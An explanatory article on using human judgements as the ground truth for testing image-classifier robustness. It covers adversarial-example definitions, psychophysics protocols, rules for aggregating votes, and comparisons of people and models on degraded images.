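# Human judgement as the standard for image-classifier robustness

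## What does it mean to use people as the oracle for an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Engineers build one by training a neural network on labelled pictures, then measure its accuracy on others they held back from training. The best-known collection of labelled pictures is ImageNet, whose usual version has 1,000 classes, including container ship, golden retriever and goldfinch.

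In a robustness test, someone alters a picture and checks whether the classifier still labels it correctly. For example, a tester could blur an ImageNet photograph labelled "goldfinch", sprinkle noise over it or overlay artificial frost. Researchers call such alterations corruptions when they choose them without reference to the model under test. To make an adversarial perturbation, an algorithm searches for a change to the pixels that makes the model return a wrong label, usually under a cap on the size of the change. A person may see no difference between the result and the original. ("Perturbation" on its own covers any deliberate alteration.) Developers can also train a model on such images, and the result is called an adversarially trained model. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, describe the gain narrowly,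 as labels that become stable under perturbations of bounded size.

To test a classifier on an altered image, the tester needs a correct answer to compare with, and normally uses the label of the original photograph, called the source label. If the classifier returned "goldfinch" before the change and something else after it, the tester records a failure. This is reasonable for faint noise, but not when the change alters the bird itself. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made two altered versions of a goldfinch photograph with the same total pixel change. One contains random noise that people cannot see and the other shows a pineapple where the goldfinch was, but both have the source label "goldfinch".

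### The test oracle

Barr, Harman and colleagues define a test oracle in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. They trace the term to William Howden's work of 1978. The oracle for a program that squares numbers is trivial, since anyone can multiply and check. Other programs, including image classifiers, exist because nobody knows the answer in advance. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) remark in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* that nobody would need to train a classifier to approximate the oracle if they had direct access to it.

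When testers don't know a program's correct output, they can check relations between its outputs instead. For example, they can check that a program's result for e^0.3 multiplied by its result for e^−0.3 is 1, without knowing the value of e^0.3. Barr and colleagues call this a metamorphic relation. The usual robustness test has the same form, since the tester requires the same label before and after a photograph is altered but doesn't establish what the altered photograph shows. The relation between exponentials follows from algebra, while the one between photographs rests on somebody's belief that this kind and amount of change doesn't affect the content.

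Dunn and colleagues express that belief as a "similarity constraint", a rule on the perturbation that, when met, means the oracle gives the same answer for the altered image as for the original. In practice the rule is often a hand-picked cap on pixel change, for instance on the ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the summed squared changes. Such a cap fails on the goldfinch photograph. The pineapple version is at an ℓ2 distance of 19, so any cap that allows the invisible noise of that size also allows the pineapple. A lower cap would exclude the pineapple, but also a lot of harmless noise that the test should include.

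A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is out of reach in general. Suppose a distance always placed pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes. Then anyone could classify a new picture perfectly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour, so building the distance is as hard as solving the original task. At some point somebody has to look at the picture. Barr and colleagues arrive at the same place for software in general: where nothing else can serve as the oracle, a human tester must check the output, and the checking is expensive. (Some researchers cut the expense by letting other models stand in for people, as surrogate oracles.)

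### Two formal definitions

Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, define an oracle as a decision process that generates the ground-truth labels for a task. It is specific to the task, has finite knowledge and is free of noise. Training is then an attempt to make a classifier, f₁, approximate the oracle, f₂, which for images is often a group of human annotators. On this account an altered picture x′ of an original x is an adversarial example if all of the following hold:

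- f₁(x) ≠ f₁(x′), so the classifier's label changes;
- the distance between x and x′ is below a small threshold, measured on the features the oracle uses;
- f₂(x) = f₂(x′), so the oracle's label does not change.

They point out that most earlier definitions left out the requirement that the oracle's label stay the same. Those definitions assumed that the oracle is continuous almost everywhere, meaning that sufficiently similar pictures share a class except in cases of probability zero. They also mostly measured similarity in raw pixels. A person deciding whether a handwritten mark is a 0 ignores the background, so a large pixel change there may make no difference to the oracle. A definition that includes the requirement makes the assumption clear, but it is harder to use because nobody can write down the features or the distance that a human annotator works with.

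Wang and colleagues also describe a machine oracle. To test a detector of malicious PDF files, other researchers disguised such files and then opened each one in a virtual machine to see whether it still attacked. This oracle is slow, but it tests the file's behaviour directly. There is no comparable way to test whether a photograph contains a goldfinch.

Tramèr and colleagues define the oracle as a function O that assigns every possible image either one of the task's classes or an extra value, ⊥, if the image is "un-labelable". The possible images include static and other arrangements of pixels that no camera would produce. A robust classifier f should agree with O wherever O assigns a class. An adversarial example, in the broadest sense, is any input x* constructed so that f(x*) ≠ O(x*).

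The extra value matters as soon as a corruption gets severe. Blur the goldfinch until only a grey smear remains. Wang's oracle has no way to decline and must still name a class. The oracle of Tramèr and colleagues returns ⊥, and then there is no correct class for the model to miss. (Read literally, the broad definition would convict every possible answer to the smear, since an ordinary classifier cannot return ⊥. Restricting the aim to images that have a class avoids this.)

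Both definitions give each image a single answer, but people do not always agree on one. Tramèr and colleagues handled disagreement with a voting rule. They showed altered handwritten digits to 40 people and counted a digit's label as changed only if at least 70% of the answers gave the same new label. The 70% threshold was a choice, and a stricter one would have left more images without an agreed label.

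Views differ on how much authority the vote has. *Adversarial Gain* (Henderson, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) treats people only as a proxy for the oracle, since image datasets record what people perceive and not a verified truth. Barr and colleagues mention a stronger view, on which correctness is a human assessment and the human oracle therefore cannot be wrong. The stronger view is plausible for "pineapple", because if nearly everyone sees a pineapple in the picture, it is hard to name a further fact that could overrule them. It is much less plausible for dog breeds, because a dog's owner may know things about the animal that no viewer could tell from the photograph. According to *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020), ImageNet's dog labels derive from descriptions on the photo site Flickr, often written by the dog's owner.

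### Judges and contestants

People play two roles in these studies that are easy to confuse. They can act as the oracle, which means their judgements define the correct answers. They can also take the same test as the model to provide a baseline accuracy, in which case the correct answers have to come from something other than their own responses.

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, tested people but did not use them as the oracle. They degraded photographs in twelve ways and had both people and neural networks sort them into 16 everyday categories, such as bird and bottle. The correct category came from the ImageNet label of the undistorted photograph, regardless of what people saw in the degraded version. A participant who saw only noise and clicked "bottle" was marked wrong if the original showed a bird, even if no other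 viewer could have done better.

The separation is even clearer in *DistortBench* (2026), where the task was to name the distortion in an image and the answer key was the list of distortions the researchers had applied. Three annotators took the test. Where at least two of them agreed, they were right on all seven images with Gaussian blur but only six of the sixteen with white noise. So people can be tested on a task even when their judgement would be a poor standard for the correct answers.

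Reznik and colleagues did the reverse. They had an image generator produce 1,008 pictures on which two adversarially trained classifiers confidently disagreed (for example, "lion" and "race car"). These pictures have no originals and so no source labels. Sixty participants chose between the two candidate labels, and the researchers scored each model by how often it matched a participant's choice. They could not measure human accuracy without a correct label to compare against, but they could measure how well people agreed with one another.

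The four classifiers used to make the pictures matched people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The design forces an average of about half, because the two models in a pair always give opposite answers, so when one matches the participant, the other does not. The result shows that none of the four stood out. Seventeen other robust models, which were not used to make the pictures, provide a fairer measure. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

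Shankar and colleagues used people both to judge models' predictions and to compete against the models, and some people did both. Three labelers first judged whether each of 182,597 distinct predictions, made by 72 models on 40,683 images, was correct. Later the same three and two newcomers, who had never seen the test images, competed against the models on 2,000 of those images. To reduce the chance that the judges would remember the answers, they stayed away from the data for six months before competing. Memory does not seem to have helped much, since the newcomers scored 95.7% and 97.3% and the former judges between 91.9% and 96.2%. The two roles were still not fully separate, because all five labelers reviewed the answer key for the 2,000 images after the contest, and all five co-wrote the study.

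A claim of "human-level" performance normally treats people as contestants rather than as the oracle, and compares their accuracy with the model's. A model can match people's accuracy and still disagree with them about a given picture.

### Four cases

When people are the judges, every perturbed image falls into one of four cases, depending on whether the human answer changes and whether the model's answer changes. The table applies when the source label was right and the model classified the original goldfinch photograph correctly.

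| Human answer | Model's answer | Example | Is the model wrong? | Result when scored on the source label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | Stays | Faint noise; model returns "goldfinch" | No | Pass, correctly |
| Stays | Changes | Faint noise; model returns another class | Yes | Failure, correctly |
| Changes | Stays | Pineapple in the bird's place; model returns "goldfinch" | Yes | Pass, mistakenly |
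| Changes | Changes | Pineapple in the bird's place; model returns a new class | No if the class is "pineapple", otherwise yes | Failure, mistakenly if the class is "pineapple" |

The source label works as the correct answer as long as the human answer stays the same. Once the human answer changes, scoring on the source label rewards a model for missing the pineapple rather than finding it. At the extreme, this favours a classifier that returns the same label for every picture, which Wang and colleagues mention as a trivial example of a robust but useless model.

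Robustness results can be misleading when altered images are assumed to keep their original labels. Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 handwritten digits to change what people read, and a model with mathematically proven robustness matched the original labels on 96% of them but the human labels on only 63%. Dunn and colleagues, who use an image generator to vary the shape, texture and position of objects, report that people judged about 80% of the resulting tests to have kept their label. They consider this high enough for revealing faults, and it probably is, since a developer can look through the failures and discard the bad tests. A failure rate based on these tests is less reliable, because the model may have been right to change its answer in about one test in five. In *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about text and images, checking whether labels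 still held lowered the measured success of common image perturbations on every dataset and for every model.

An image too smeared for people to label fits none of the four rows. If its source label is "goldfinch", scoring against that label passes a model that answers "goldfinch" and fails a model that answers anything else, although no viewer could say which did better.

The table's starting assumptions can also fail. Shankar and colleagues found that 18.2% of the ImageNet validation images they reviewed have more than one correct label. A photograph labelled "desk" may also show a laptop, a keyboard and a mouse. If slight noise changes a model's answer from "desk" to "laptop", scoring against the source label counts this as a failure, while a human judge would accept both answers. The model may also have been wrong about the original, in which case the tester learns little about the perturbation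 from a wrong answer afterwards. A single accuracy figure for the altered images doesn't show whether the model was right about the originals. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps each model's answers to the clean and altered versions of an image together, so that a tester can see which answers changed. The tester still has to show people the altered image to fill in the human column of the table.

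## How are human judgements of perturbed images collected and compared fairly?

What people report seeing in an altered image depends partly on the viewing time, the screen and the answers they can choose from. A group at the University of Tübingen fixed these details in a protocol whose data other researchers still use. For example, *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) compares new models with the group's human participants.

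### One trial of the Tübingen protocol

Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, applied the protocol to four kinds of degradation, and Geirhos and colleagues extended it to twelve a year later. The participant sits in a dark room, chin on a rest, 123 cm from the screen. One trial runs like this:

1. A small square appears in the centre for 300 milliseconds (ms), so that the participant looks there.
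2. The photograph, about 6 cm wide, replaces it for 200 ms.
3. A patch of random noise covers the same spot for another 200 ms.
4. Sixteen icons appear for 1,500 ms, one for each category, and the participant clicks on the best match.

Participants guess if they are unsure. They can change their answer, and the last click counts. After 2.2 seconds the next trial starts whether or not they have answered, and a missing answer counts as wrong. Geirhos and colleagues report that participants gave no answer in 1.9% of trials on average. A session of 1,280 trials takes 47 minutes.

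The noise in step 3 acts as a mask. The networks in these studies process an image in a single pass from input to output, whereas the brain has many feedback connections and could keep processing an image after it disappears. The short exposure and the mask limit this extra processing as much as experimenters know how to.

ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too many and too specific to offer people as answers. Nobody can search a list that long in a second and a half, few people know the names of a hundred dog breeds, and people normally call a German shepherd a "dog". The researchers therefore took everyday categories from another image collection, Microsoft COCO, and matched ImageNet's classes to them using WordNet, a database of words that records, for example, that a goldfinch is a kind of bird. Someone who sees the goldfinch should therefore click "bird". The researchers kept the 16 categories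 that were unambiguous and had enough pictures.

A model still returns a probability for each of the 1,000 classes, so the researchers must convert these to a choice among 16. In 2018 they added up the probabilities within each category. In 2021 Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues averaged them instead, in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. Suppose "dog" covers 100 classes and "bear" covers four, and a model gives each dog class a probability of 0.004 and each bear class 0.05. Adding gives 0.4 for dog and 0.2 for bear, so the model's answer is "dog". Averaging gives 0.004 for dog and 0.05 for bear, so the answer is "bear".

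Averaging corrects for a difference between training and test. ImageNet has roughly equal numbers of pictures per class, so in this example the model trained on 25 times as many dogs as bears and will lean towards "dog" when the evidence is poor. The test shows equally many pictures from each category. If category c has n_c classes, the share of each class changes from 1/1000 in training to 1/(16 × n_c) in the test. Bayes' rule says to multiply each probability by the ratio of the two. Apart from a constant, the score for category c is then

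(1/n_c) × Σ p(k | image), summed over the classes k in c,

which is the average. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues call this mapping optimal. That holds if the model's probabilities are accurate, and on badly distorted images they often aren't. In the 2018 experiments all three networks became more certain again at some of the higher levels of noise.

The public 2021 dataset contains 85,120 trials from 90 participants on 17 sets of altered images. Twelve sets repeat the earlier degradations, and five contain images such as sketches and silhouettes. The main improvement was that everyone in an experiment saw the same images. In 2018 each participant saw a separate random selection, so researchers could measure how accurate people were at a given noise level but not whether several people agreed about a given photograph.

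### Laboratory or online

Four people judged each of the twelve repeated degradations, and between five and ten judged each of the other sets. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues defend using few observers and many trials because in their laboratory they could time each image to the millisecond, calibrate the monitor, test everyone's eyesight and make sure that nobody was doing something else. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, also preferred a laboratory, because they could not control viewing distance or screen brightness on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Blur is less noticeable from further away, and a picture at 3% contrast may vanish on a badly adjusted screen. Some adversarial perturbations are smaller than one step on an ordinary display's colour scale, so the screen cannot show them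 to the participant.

Researchers who run studies online can partly make up for this with attention checks, which are items with an obvious answer, and exclude people who fail them. Dodge and Karam did a similar check in their laboratory by first having their eight participants classify undistorted pictures, shown for 100 ms. The participants got 99.3% right, so their later errors probably came from the distortion and not from carelessness. Researchers can safely exclude people based on their answers to clean images, but excluding those who give unusual answers to the distorted images would create false agreement.

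Showing a participant the same image more than once is a problem because people remember pictures. Geirhos and colleagues never repeated an image for a participant within an experiment. Dodge and Karam showed the most distorted version first and a milder one only after a wrong answer, assuming that anyone who recognises the worse version would also recognise the better one. This saves many trials but inflates scores, because a lucky guess also counts as correct at every milder level. With eight categories, a person guessing blindly would score 12.5% at the strongest distortion and 23% at the next level. Dodge and Karam ran the networks through the same procedure, so human and network scores are at least inflated in the same way.

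Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues gave participants €10 an hour or course credit, plus a bonus of up to €15 for accuracy. They spent €647.50 on participants in total, or about one cent per answer for 14 of their 17 image sets. The other three sets came from an earlier study. The calibrated equipment and the experimenter's time presumably cost far more. When groups are small, each participant has a large effect on the results. Only three people took part in the 2018 colour experiment, and one of them was an author of the study.

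### From several answers to one label

The Tübingen researchers scored everyone against the source label, so they never had to combine people's answers. Anyone who uses people as the oracle has to combine them. Tramèr and colleagues set their threshold at 70% of the answers. When Dodge and Karam selected images that people found easy, they required at least 90% of participants to be right.

Whether people may answer "can't tell" can change the label an image receives. Suppose ten people look at a badly blurred photograph of a bird against a blue sky. Four answer "bird", one answers "airplane" and five choose "can't tell". If the experimenter removes the "can't tell" button, those five might notice the sky and guess "airplane", which would then have six votes to four for "bird".

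| Rule | Count | Oracle's label |
|---|---|---|
| Most votes, ignoring "can't tell" | Bird 4, airplane 1 | Bird |
| At least 70% of those who named something | Bird 80% | Bird |
| Most votes, counting "can't tell" as an answer | Can't tell 5, bird 4, airplane 1 | Unlabelable |
| At least 70% of all ten | Can't tell 50%, bird 40% | None |
| Majority, with no "can't tell" option | Airplane 6, bird 4 | Airplane |

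A model that answers "bird" passes under the first two rules and fails under the last. Under the other two, the tester has to leave the picture out, but for different reasons. "Unlabelable" means that people can't identify the object, while "none" means only that no answer reached the threshold. That would also happen if half the group were sure of "bird" and the other half equally sure of "airplane".

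A forced choice hides this, because a guess looks just like a confident answer. In their 2021 benchmark, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues deal with the problem by leaving out every level of distortion at which average human accuracy is below 20% (blind guessing would give 6.25%), including contrasts of 3% and 1%. This rule is crude, because it discards any picture that people could still recognise at those levels and keeps a level at which three answers in four are wrong.

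It also matters how many people vote and how many answers they can choose from. With four voters, a 70% rule requires three to agree. If all four guess blindly among 16 categories, at least three will agree only about 1.5% of the time. With two options, they will do so 62.5% of the time. Agreement in a two-option test is therefore weak evidence that people recognised anything, and even with 16 options guesses are rarely blind, as the blue sky shows. (Some datasets avoid the problem of choosing a rule by keeping the whole spread of answers.)

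### What makes a comparison fair

When a study compares people's performance with a classifier's, instead of using their judgements as the standard, it matters whether both took the same test. Buckner complains in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* that researchers examine the performance of artificial systems sceptically but seldom look as hard at the human performance they compare it with.

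Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between what a system knows (competence) and what it does when tested (performance). Performance does not always reflect competence. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests that they do know about gravity but have poor control of their hands. Firestone asks researchers to rule out such superficial obstacles before concluding that people and machines see differently. Researchers can give the machine a human limitation, such as blurred input, or give people a machine's limitation, such as a fixed list of answers. If the same test would suit only people or only machines, they can adapt it for each.

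Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, show how much the last of these can matter. Shimon Ullman's group had cropped and shrunk photographs until more than half of their participants failed to recognise the object. At the final step, the share of people who were right fell by 0.71 on average. The drop for computer models was only 0.14, and Ullman's group concluded that the models lacked features that are critical for human recognition. But human responses had determined where the cropping stopped. When Funke and colleagues let a network select its own smallest recognisable crops, its drop was 0.99, so it also had a sharp limit, but in different places from people's. Although they tested only one network this way, one is enough to undermine a general claim that machines have no such limit.

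The answers people can choose from can also create or remove a difference between their judgements and a network's. Some networks confidently label certain patterns of static "crossword puzzle", which no one would say unprompted. In an experiment by Firestone and Zhou, people had to choose from a few ImageNet labels, as the network does, and they picked the network's label more often than chance would predict. This makes the network's answer less strange, but the picture still isn't a crossword puzzle. If the people whose judgements set the standard were offered only those labels, they would have to name images they would otherwise call meaningless.

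Practice should teach people the task without training them on the distortions. In the 2021 experiments, each participant did 320 practice trials on undistorted pictures, with a beep after every mistake, so they could learn where the icons were. During the real trials they saw only their average score after each block, so they got no correction on blurred or noisy images. This roughly matches the situation of a network trained on clean photographs.

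Comparisons between people and networks are only roughly fair, because people have seen fog and bad photographs before. Dodge and Karam argue that testing people against networks trained only on clean images gives people an unfair advantage. They therefore also trained networks on a mixture in which half the images were distorted, and this narrowed the gap. This arguably overcorrects, since the networks practised on exactly the kinds of blur and noise in the test and the participants did not. Geirhos and colleagues doubt that human robustness comes from having met each disturbance before, and point out that people can recognise objects through a shower of confetti the first time they see one. Adjusting the training data cannot settle this disagreement, because nobody can list everything a participant has seen. *Comparing supervised learning dynamics* (2024) instead gives people and networks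 the same learning conditions and follows both as they learn. The networks needed no more examples than people did but were slower to apply what they had learned to new cases.

Even a careful comparison only covers the models it tests. Firestone cites judging whether two shapes are the same as a case where the difference between people and machines survives fair testing. People learned one such task from six examples, while the best network in a study by Kim and colleagues was still near chance after a million. Funke and colleagues then showed that a larger network, pretrained on ImageNet, could learn the same-different tasks in a related set of problems from 28,000 images. They also object to any comparison based on the number of examples, because people come to the task with a lifetime of visual experience.

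### How exposure time changes the verdict

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, measured how much the result depends on viewing time. They rendered 3D models of 51 objects, each upright and in up to two unusual orientations, for 147 images in all. Participants chose between two labels, such as "stretcher" and "matchstick". Twelve people saw each image for 40 ms and another twelve for 150 ms, with a mask afterwards. Participants then saw the same images again with no time limit and took two seconds on average to answer.

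| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Five image-only networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

People and the image-only networks do about equally well on rotated objects when people see each image for 40 ms, but people lead by 32 points when they have no time limit. A researcher using the same images and networks could therefore report either a tie or a large human lead, depending on the viewing time.

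In the last condition, viewing time changed, but people had also seen the images before and could check each picture against the two labels, which were on screen from the start. Ollikka and colleagues expect the earlier viewing to have made a negligible difference. The comparison between 40 and 150 ms avoids both problems, because two separate groups saw the images for the first time and read the labels afterwards. Accuracy on rotated objects still rose by almost 19 points, so time matters by itself. It is less clear how much of the remaining ten points is due to time.

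The choice of images also favoured people. The orientations were chosen using another network, EfficientNet, which misclassified nearly half of the rotated images. The five networks in the table averaged 54.2% on those images and 80.0% on the rotated images that EfficientNet classified correctly. People with unlimited time were almost perfect on both, so they would still lead without this selection, but by less.

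Gemini 1.5 Flash, which takes both text and images, nearly matched people who had unlimited time. Like them, it received the two labels with the picture. Its training data may also have included the objects, because the 3D models were available online. Rewording the question lowered Gemini's accuracy from 95% to 91% on the orientations that EfficientNet had misclassified.

The right exposure time depends on the purpose of the comparison. A brief, masked view is reasonable for comparing a single-pass network with the first moments of human vision. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues used 200 ms for this reason, and acknowledge that people might do better with longer. Their finding that the best models match or beat people on most of their image sets therefore applies to people who viewed the images for only 200 ms. When people serve as the oracle, there is no reason to limit their viewing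 time so tightly. In the experiment with rotated objects, nearly a third of the answers given after 40 ms were wrong, while comparable participants made almost no mistakes when they had two seconds.

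## Who loses accuracy faster as images degrade, people or models?

In 2017, models lost accuracy much faster than people as images degraded. The best models have since caught up with people on most kinds of degraded photograph and passed them on several. It is less clear how much of this comes from better recognition and how much from training data that already includes blurred, noisy or damaged pictures.

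### Dog breeds under noise and blur

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, asked people and networks to tell apart ten breeds of dog, chosen because they are easy to confuse. They added one of two distortions to ImageNet photographs, each at five strengths: Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, or Gaussian blur, which mixes every pixel with its neighbours. The noise had a standard deviation of 40 to 200 (pixel values normally run from 0 to 255). They went as high as 200 because people in early trials still did well at 100.

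Fifteen people did the task on Mechanical Turk, with no time limit and with example photographs of each breed to consult. They averaged 92.9% on undistorted photographs. Dodge and Karam discarded the answers of one person who scored 8%, which is below chance. The three networks, VGG16, Inception v3 and ResNet-50, were pretrained on ImageNet and given a new final layer for the ten breeds. They roughly matched people on clean photographs but fell far behind on noisy and blurred ones. Extra training on noise or blur helped, but the networks stayed well below people even on the distortion they had been trained on. People lost accuracy faster to blur than to noise, while networks lost it faster to noise. At the highest distortion strengths, networks without the extra training assigned most photographs to one or two breeds, regardless of the correct breed.

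People had plenty of time under these conditions, and took a median of six seconds over each clean photograph. When Dodge and Karam limited views to 100 ms in a follow-up, people still did far better than networks trained on clean images. Extra training on distorted images brought the networks close to people except at the strongest distortions, where people kept a lead. But the follow-up also replaced the dog breeds with animals as different as flamingos and crocodiles, and Dodge and Karam suspect that colour alone may be enough to recognise some of them. The gap may therefore have narrowed because people had less time, or because the networks had an easier task.

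### Twelve degradations

Geirhos and colleagues showed people images from everyday categories for 200 ms and used a much wider range of degradations. They compared people with VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, all trained only on ordinary ImageNet photographs. People and networks were about equally accurate on greyscale images and images with inverted colours. People were slightly more accurate on low-contrast images and on two manipulations of an image's component wave patterns. Their advantage was larger on blur, uniform noise, rotation, three kinds of warping called eidolons, and high-pass images, which keep little besides edges.

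For uniform noise, the researchers reduced each greyscale photograph to 30% contrast and then shifted every pixel by a random amount up to a limit. With a limit of 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, people still chose the right category 75% of the time. As the noise grew, the networks gave more and more of their answers to a few categories, until ResNet-152 answered "bottle" to almost everything. Perhaps a network still had the information and merely had a lopsided preference. Geirhos and colleagues tried to correct for this by making a ResNet-50 draw its answers at random from its own flattened probabilities, so that they spread over the categories as evenly as people's did. Its accuracy at the 0.1 level then fell below 10%, against 6.25% for blind guessing. (Drawing answers at random costs accuracy by itself, so a cleverer correction might have done better.)

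### What training on a distortion does

People might have done better only because they had seen more degraded images. To test how much familiarity could help a network, Geirhos and colleagues trained several from scratch, each on photographs with one kind of distortion. Each network beat people by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on. Dodge and Karam's networks had not done so even after extra training, but that training used only 250 photographs, while Geirhos and colleagues used about a fifth of ImageNet's 1.3 million.

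The skill a network gained from training on one distortion did not carry over to others. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a random share of the pixels fully black or white, scored at chance on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel a little.

Salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise look much alike to a person, but they pose different problems for a network. Both were added to photographs at 30% contrast, in which every pixel lies between 0.35 and 0.65. Salt-and-pepper noise turns some pixels black or white (0 or 1) and leaves the rest exact, so a network could learn to ignore the black and white pixels and use the others. That rule would be useless against uniform noise, which changes nearly every pixel. This is a guess about what the network learned, because the experiment measured only accuracy.

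Training on a wider variety of images did not make networks robust to noise they had not seen. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks, each on eight types of image that left out one of the two noises. Both networks reached high accuracy on all eight types but only 11% to 14% on the noise left out of their training. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

There is less evidence about people than about networks. The researchers tested people on uniform noise but not on salt-and-pepper noise. They believed people would do about as well on both, but based this on informal viewing. The result for networks is still a problem for testers, because a high score on a distortion may mean only that the model was trained on it. The tester therefore has to know what was in the training data.

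### Larger training sets

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), the Tübingen group tested 52 models on its 17 sets of altered images. The scores below are averages over all 17 sets.

| Model | Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | about 1 million | 55.9% |
| ResNet-50, BiT-M | 14 million | 65.4% |
| ResNet-50, SWSL | 940 million | 67.7% |
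| ViT-L | about 1 million | 70.6% |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3% |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% |

The first three rows have nearly the same architecture, so most of the roughly 12-point gain probably comes from the training. ViT-L is a vision transformer, a newer type of network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. CLIP learned from web images paired with text. People scored close to CLIP, somewhat below the ViT-L trained on 14 million images and far below Noisy Student. These averages exclude the levels at which people scored under 20%, which if anything favours people.

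The best models beat people on twelve of the image sets. People remained ahead on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred photographs and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

Statistical analysis found a clear effect of training-set size on accuracy and no separate effect of using a transformer. A large training set is not sufficient, however, since a version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50 did poorly despite its 400 million training images. Some models also improved without any new photographs. SimCLR, which learns from cropped, recoloured and blurred copies of ImageNet pictures, did unusually well on uniform noise even though its training copies had no such noise. Ordinary networks trained on the same altered copies did equally well. Training on one kind of alteration can therefore sometimes help with another, contrary to what the 2018 results for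 two kinds of noise suggested.

Adversarial training had the opposite effect. The most strongly trained of five such models averaged 50.1%, while the version without adversarial training averaged 54.5%. Rotating the picture by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%.

A larger training set also contains more kinds of degraded images, which makes the gains from additional data hard to interpret. The Tübingen researchers thought that CLIP's training data probably did not include many eidolon images, but probably did include more greyscale and low-contrast images than ImageNet.

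### LAION-C

This problem affects ImageNet-C, for years the standard robustness test, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts to ImageNet photographs. These effects were new to models trained only on ImageNet's clean pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a huge collection of web images that many newer models train on, and easily found photographs with similar noise, blur, weather effects and compression damage. A model trained on LAION may therefore score well on ImageNet-C because its training data included similar images.

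Their replacement, LAION-C, has six artificial distortions that should be rare even on the web:

- Mosaic replaces each small tile of the photograph with a piece of another picture of similar average colour.
- Vertical Lines redraws the photograph as short, bent strokes of colour.
- Glitched shifts strips of the image sideways and pulls its colour channels apart.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14 × 14 grid.
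- Geometric Shapes scatters 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures over the image.
- Stickers pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.

Each distortion has five intensities. With 273 photographs in each of 16 categories, this makes 131,040 test images.

Li and colleagues give two more reasons to think LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C. Models scored lower on it, and its images are further from LAION's on a standard measure of distance between image collections (about 70, compared with 40 for ImageNet-C). Neither reason is conclusive, because heavier damage of a common type could also lower scores and increase the distance. The search through LAION is more direct evidence, but it shows only that ordinary corruptions occur there, not how often.

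Nineteen students each completed 600 trials, for 11,400 in all. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on a category. They practised on other distortions, so the six in the test were new to them. The researchers also evaluated 58 vision models and two multimodal models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which take both text and images. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five intensities. "Best model" is the highest score among the 16 vision models (including EVA-02) and two multimodal models with published results for each distortion.

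| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-02 | Best model | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 53.6% | 42.8% | 34.9% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 37.0% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 65.1% | 46.2% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 93.6% | 98.6% | 80.1% | 84.4% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 76.4% | 81.0% | 54.2% | 60.9% |
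| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 40.6% | 53.4% | 36.5% | 38.1% |
| Average | 47.0% | 55.2% | 66.8% | 70.5% | 54.1% | 50.2% |

Low scores could mean that the distortions had destroyed the information needed for an answer. To check, Li and colleagues took a large vision transformer and trained it further on more than 336,000 ImageNet photographs with these same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic, from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers and to about 90% or more on the other four. At the strongest level of Vertical Lines, where people had beaten every model, it went from 19.4% to 90.0%. (For Geometric Shapes and Stickers, the study's breakdown by intensity contradicts its averages before the extra training, so the size of those two gains is uncertain.)

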